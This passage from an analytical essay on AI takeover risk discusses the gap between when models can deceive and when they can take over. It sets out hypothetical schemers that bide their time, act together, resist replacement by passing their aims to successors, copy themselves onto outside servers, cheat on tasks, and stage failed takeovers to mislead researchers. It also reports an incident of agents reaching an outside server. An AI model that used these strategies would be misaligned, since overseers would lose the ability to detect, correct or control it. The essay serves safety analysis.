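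Anthropic's recent record suggests that progress has already sped up. METR concluded in November 2026 that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. At double the pace, a gap that would have taken two years to cross would take one, and METR's range implies between eight and 18 months.

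METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, and it attributed most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research. METR's figure measures task performance, so it can't replace the essay's figures for effective compute. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the benchmark index behind the estimate may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

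Faster AI progress doesn't always shorten the gap, even though it affects how quickly the risks increase. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the pace of progress determines that speed, in a response printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Suppose D is one year away and T is five years away because a takeover would have to wait for factories to build enough robots. The gap is then four years. If software improves twice as fast but robot production doesn't speed up, D arrives in six months, T still arrives in five years, and the gap grows to four and a half years. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, which don't include deceiving auditors for a year or keeping a power station running.

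### When no model lands in the gap

Capability rises in steps, one model at a time, so the gap could exist without any model falling in it. Strawberry Calm equates one GPT generation with about three orders of magnitude. If every new model is three orders above the last, a gap one order wide has a one-in-three chance of containing a model, assuming its position relative to the steps is random. Otherwise, the last model below the gap hides its aims clumsily and the next one can take over. People would then never see a model that deceives skillfully but can't take over, even though D was below T.

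Frequent training makes such a jump less likely. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026. At that rate, if the gap took four months to cross, Anthropic would probably finish at least two models within it. But people who follow only released models could see one large jump even if the company's staff saw several small steps.

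Developers can make the steps smaller still by saving copies of a model during training and testing each one. They would see how abilities grow, but they might not see the gap, because a misaligned copy that had reached D would pass the tests just as an aligned one would.

### Hubinger, Shah and Kokotajlo on warning shots

Even if misaligned models spend time in the gap, people will get a warning only if the models do something visible. Three AI safety researchers, Evan Hubinger, Rohin Shah and Daniel Kokotajlo, debated whether the models would do so. Their debate was in the comments on Hubinger's 2020 post about homogeneity, or how similar the advanced AIs in use at any one time will be.

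Hubinger expects advanced AIs to be very similar to one another. Training an advanced model costs far more than running it, so most organisations will use copies of an existing one, and competitors will imitate the method that worked first. Developers will also use each model to help build the next. If the first advanced model is deceptive and nobody notices during training, most of the AIs in use will be deceptive too, with similar aims. They can all wait for the best moment and act together, in a way that people can't recover from. A lone deceiver, by contrast, might have to act too early, because an AI with different aims could act first or replace it.

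Shah replied that for there to be no warning, the AIs as a group would have to jump suddenly from hardly being able to deceive anyone to carrying out a coordinated treacherous turn. He thought the standard reasons to expect gradual progress in one AI apply equally to a group. He also pointed out that people are very similar to each other and still fail to coordinate. In his view, similarity makes AIs less likely to expose one another, but people could still catch an incompetent deceiver, prove that a model was misaligned, or see a model gamble on a bad plan because its developers were about to replace it.

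Kokotajlo then argued that there could be no warnings even if all progress is gradual. He distinguished skill at taking over, at deception, and at knowing whether a takeover would succeed. If an AI becomes good at deception and at judging its chances before it becomes able to take over, it has no reason to try until it can win. Its first attempt then succeeds, so there is no earlier failed attempt to serve as a warning.

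Part of Kokotajlo's condition is that deception comes before takeover, which is the same as saying that the gap exists. He argued that a gap makes failed takeover attempts less likely if the systems in it judge their own strength well. He therefore rejected the hope that failed attempts would come before successful ones, a hope he linked to the term "sordid stumble".

His analogy was a ship's captain who suspects the crew might mutiny. Sensible mutineers keep quiet until morale is low enough, the captain is unpopular enough, and enough of the crew know the others feel the same way. Discontent can grow for months without the captain getting any warning.

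The mutiny analogy is imperfect. Mutineers have to sound out their shipmates, any of whom might tell the captain, while copies of a model with the same aims may not need to recruit each other, so they could give less warning. But overseers can sometimes read a model's reasoning, which could give them warning that a captain, who can't read the crew's thoughts, wouldn't get.

Shah accepted the analogy for attempts to take over the world, but he expected AIs to commit lesser offenses, just as sailors who keep quiet about a mutiny may still steal rum. People deceive each other all the time without being able to take over the world, and he saw no reason why AIs would be different. For example, an AI might trick a chief executive into giving it all of a company's money.

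Kokotajlo objected that the company would want to recover its money and would at least shut the AI down. The theft would make sense only if the AI could protect what it gained, perhaps by lobbying for legal rights or building a copy of itself in North Korea, or if it had a short-term goal and didn't care what happened afterwards. He thought people were like a world of many different AIs, and in such a world he too expected warnings. Shah answered that people are probably more alike than AIs will be, since people share nearly all their genes and grow up in fairly similar surroundings, while developers train AIs for very different tasks.

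I find neither side's comparison with people decisive, because it leaves out what a deceiver gives up by acting now.

A human embezzler has no chance of ruling the world, so he can't lose that chance by stealing. A scheming AI that expects to reach T within a year has much more to lose from being caught. Shah's comparison therefore works best for AIs that don't expect to take over later, or don't care what happens later.

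Shah also put numbers on the kinds of warning he expected.

| Severity | Shah's examples | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, with some damage, mostly to trust | A personal assistant pretends not to know how to use a scheduling tool; a cleaning robot knowingly sweeps dust under the rug | 95% |
| Moderate, comparable to crimes | An AI that runs a company embezzles money; another runs a Ponzi scheme | 90% |
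| Major, with lots of damage and huge news coverage | An AI blows up an "enemy building" and hides the plan from everyone, including its users | 60% |
| Strong | An AI tries to take over the world and fails | 20% |

Each percentage assumes that progress is gradual and that people still haven't solved the problem in practice by the time AIs able to cause that row's level of damage on purpose are doing a significant amount of work. The second assumption differs between rows, so subtracting 20% from 60% doesn't give the chance of a major incident without a failed takeover. The last row excludes attempts that only other AIs stop, because Shah thought people would already have lost meaningful control by then. He described his 20% as little more than a refusal to rule the possibility out.

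Many of these warnings could come from systems well below D. For example, a robot that hides dust under a rug is deceiving clumsily, and someone will eventually find the dust. The table is therefore evidence that people will see some AI deception, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they will see any from a system in the gap.

By this point, Shah and Kokotajlo largely agreed that a failed takeover attempt might never come, but they still disagreed about how much lesser incidents would matter. Kokotajlo expected them to make institutions only moderately more cautious. Shah thought they could persuade experts, who could then persuade politicians if they agreed with one another and had a simple explanation. Hubinger counted as warnings only cases in which a model in real use causes obvious harm while trying to evade detection, and by default he expected none. He thought a model that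 wanted to take over could bide its time.

### Why a skilled deceiver might act early

Waiting is risky for a schemer if developers might change or replace it before it reaches T. Suppose it is sure to win if it reaches T with its aims and position intact, but developers have a 10% chance each month of retraining or replacing it before then. Its chance of lasting that long is 73% if T is three months away and only 8% if T is two years away. Acting now on a plan with a 15% chance of success would be worse than waiting in the first case and better in the second. A longer gap therefore gives a system more reason to gamble and gives people a better chance of seeing it fail.

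But this reason disappears if the system expects its successor to share its aims. Hubinger thought shared aims were likely, since developers often build a new model by fine-tuning an old one, and a deceptive model that helps train its successor could pass on its aims. A system confident that it could do this might cooperate with its replacement.

A deceiver could also misjudge its strength. Models have been overconfident about coding tasks, and the OpenAI agents prepared for a check that nobody had switched on. A system that excels at hacking might underestimate how hard it is to keep factories running, and act long before it reached T. Such a mistake becomes more likely as the number of independent systems grows. If 20 independent systems each have a 5% chance of overestimating themselves badly enough to act, the chance that at least one does is 64%. If all 20 are copies that reason alike,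 the chance could be close to 5%, but they might all act at once.

A system whose only goal is a high score on its current task gains nothing by waiting until it could take over, so it might cheat as soon as cheating looked worthwhile. Catching it would warn developers about a problem in how they train models, but would reveal little about systems that scheme patiently. People will tend to catch the deceivers that are hasty, overconfident or short-sighted. If developers removed only those, the deceivers that remained could be the ones best at waiting.

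### What people would learn from a warning

A skilled deceiver might also *arrange* to be caught. Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, points out that a failed takeover attempt could be a mistake or a gamble, or it could be a performance designed to teach people the wrong lesson. He gives two simple examples:

- **False reassurance.** A model tries to take over when developers train it without a certain system prompt (standing instructions that developers give a model), and behaves well when they train it with one. The developers conclude that the prompt prevents takeovers and rely on it for a more capable model.
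- **Delay.** A model that has already copied itself onto outside servers stages a failed attempt. Alarmed companies pause their other training runs, which gives the hidden copies more time and fewer rivals.

This is a more ambitious version of Bostrom's AI that malfunctions on purpose and accepts its own termination. Lermen worries more broadly about experiments on systems that understand the experiments. An apple doesn't know that a physicist is measuring its fall, but a very capable AI might predict what researchers will infer from its behaviour and what they will do next.

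The trick is risky for the AI because it has to predict how several companies and governments will react, and because the trick invites the kind of investigation that a hidden system would want to avoid. People can also be too suspicious. If they treated every failure as staged, they could never learn from one. They can reduce the problem by relying most on lessons that hold whatever the AI intended. If an agent escapes through a flaw in a server, it makes sense to repair the flaw even if the agent wanted people to find it. A conclusion that the model's goals are now safe deserves much more suspicion.

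People can also disagree about a warning that nobody staged. The economist Joshua Gans had argued that society should wait for evidence of harm from AI and then act on it. After reading the outside investigators' analysis of the Hugging Face incident, he wrote in *It's worse* (Gans, 2026) that the moment had come, much faster than he had imagined. Two months later, in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) blamed the panic on stories promoted by the AI industry. He thought that OpenAI had failed to restrict its agents properly and that they had followed a logical path to an outside server.

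Both men may be right about the facts, since poor restrictions and alarming behaviour can occur together. But they drew opposite conclusions from an incident with thousands of pages of evidence. An incident during the gap would probably leave less evidence, because the system would be better at hiding it.

The AI companies' response was also mixed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said his support for much stronger regulation would depend on better evidence of imminent, concrete danger. In September 2026, after the year's hacking incidents, he called for the whole industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not. At the time, METR was inside Anthropic collecting the data that showed progress there at about twice its earlier pace. A warning lengthens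 the gap only if companies slow down or people keep T high by limiting what AI systems can control.

### Wide, narrow and empty gaps

To see how the width of the gap matters, suppose AI systems start at level 0 and advance one level a year, and takeover becomes possible at level 10.

| Gap | D | Years in which experts can usually catch misaligned systems | Years in which a misaligned system can hide but not take over |
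|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Narrow | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Empty | 10 | 10 | 0 |

With a wide gap, overseers have six years in which even a skilled deceiver can't take over. In that time they could improve tools that read models' internal activity, test them on models with planted aims, and get useful work from systems they don't trust. But the warnings from clumsy deceivers would fade after year four, and skilled ones might give none. Developers would see fewer and fewer incidents and could easily conclude that their training had worked. People who were waiting for evidence, as Gans once recommended, might relax just as the most deceptive period began. Six years is also long enough for undetected deceivers to spoil safety research or to gain trust and, with it, more access, which would lower T.

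With a narrow gap, misaligned systems keep getting caught until shortly before they become dangerous. Nine years of failures would give people many chances to learn how misalignment arises and to persuade governments that it does. But they would have learned almost entirely from clumsy deceivers. They would have one year to find out whether the same methods work on skilled ones, or two months if progress were six times faster. No company could design an experiment, run it and change its training methods in two months, so companies would need to decide beforehand what evidence would make them stop.

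These benefits of a narrow gap depend on D being high. If the gap is narrow because T has fallen to 5 while D is still 4, people get only four years of warnings and then one year before a takeover becomes possible.

If the gap is empty, the first system that can reliably hide its aims can also take over, so nobody can study a skilled deceiver that is too weak to do so. Every earlier failure comes from a system that experts could usually catch. Researchers could still build partial substitutes, such as models that are skilled at one form of concealment and have no access to the outside world. Companies would have to decide whether to train the next model using evidence from those substitutes and from the clumsy deceivers they had caught.
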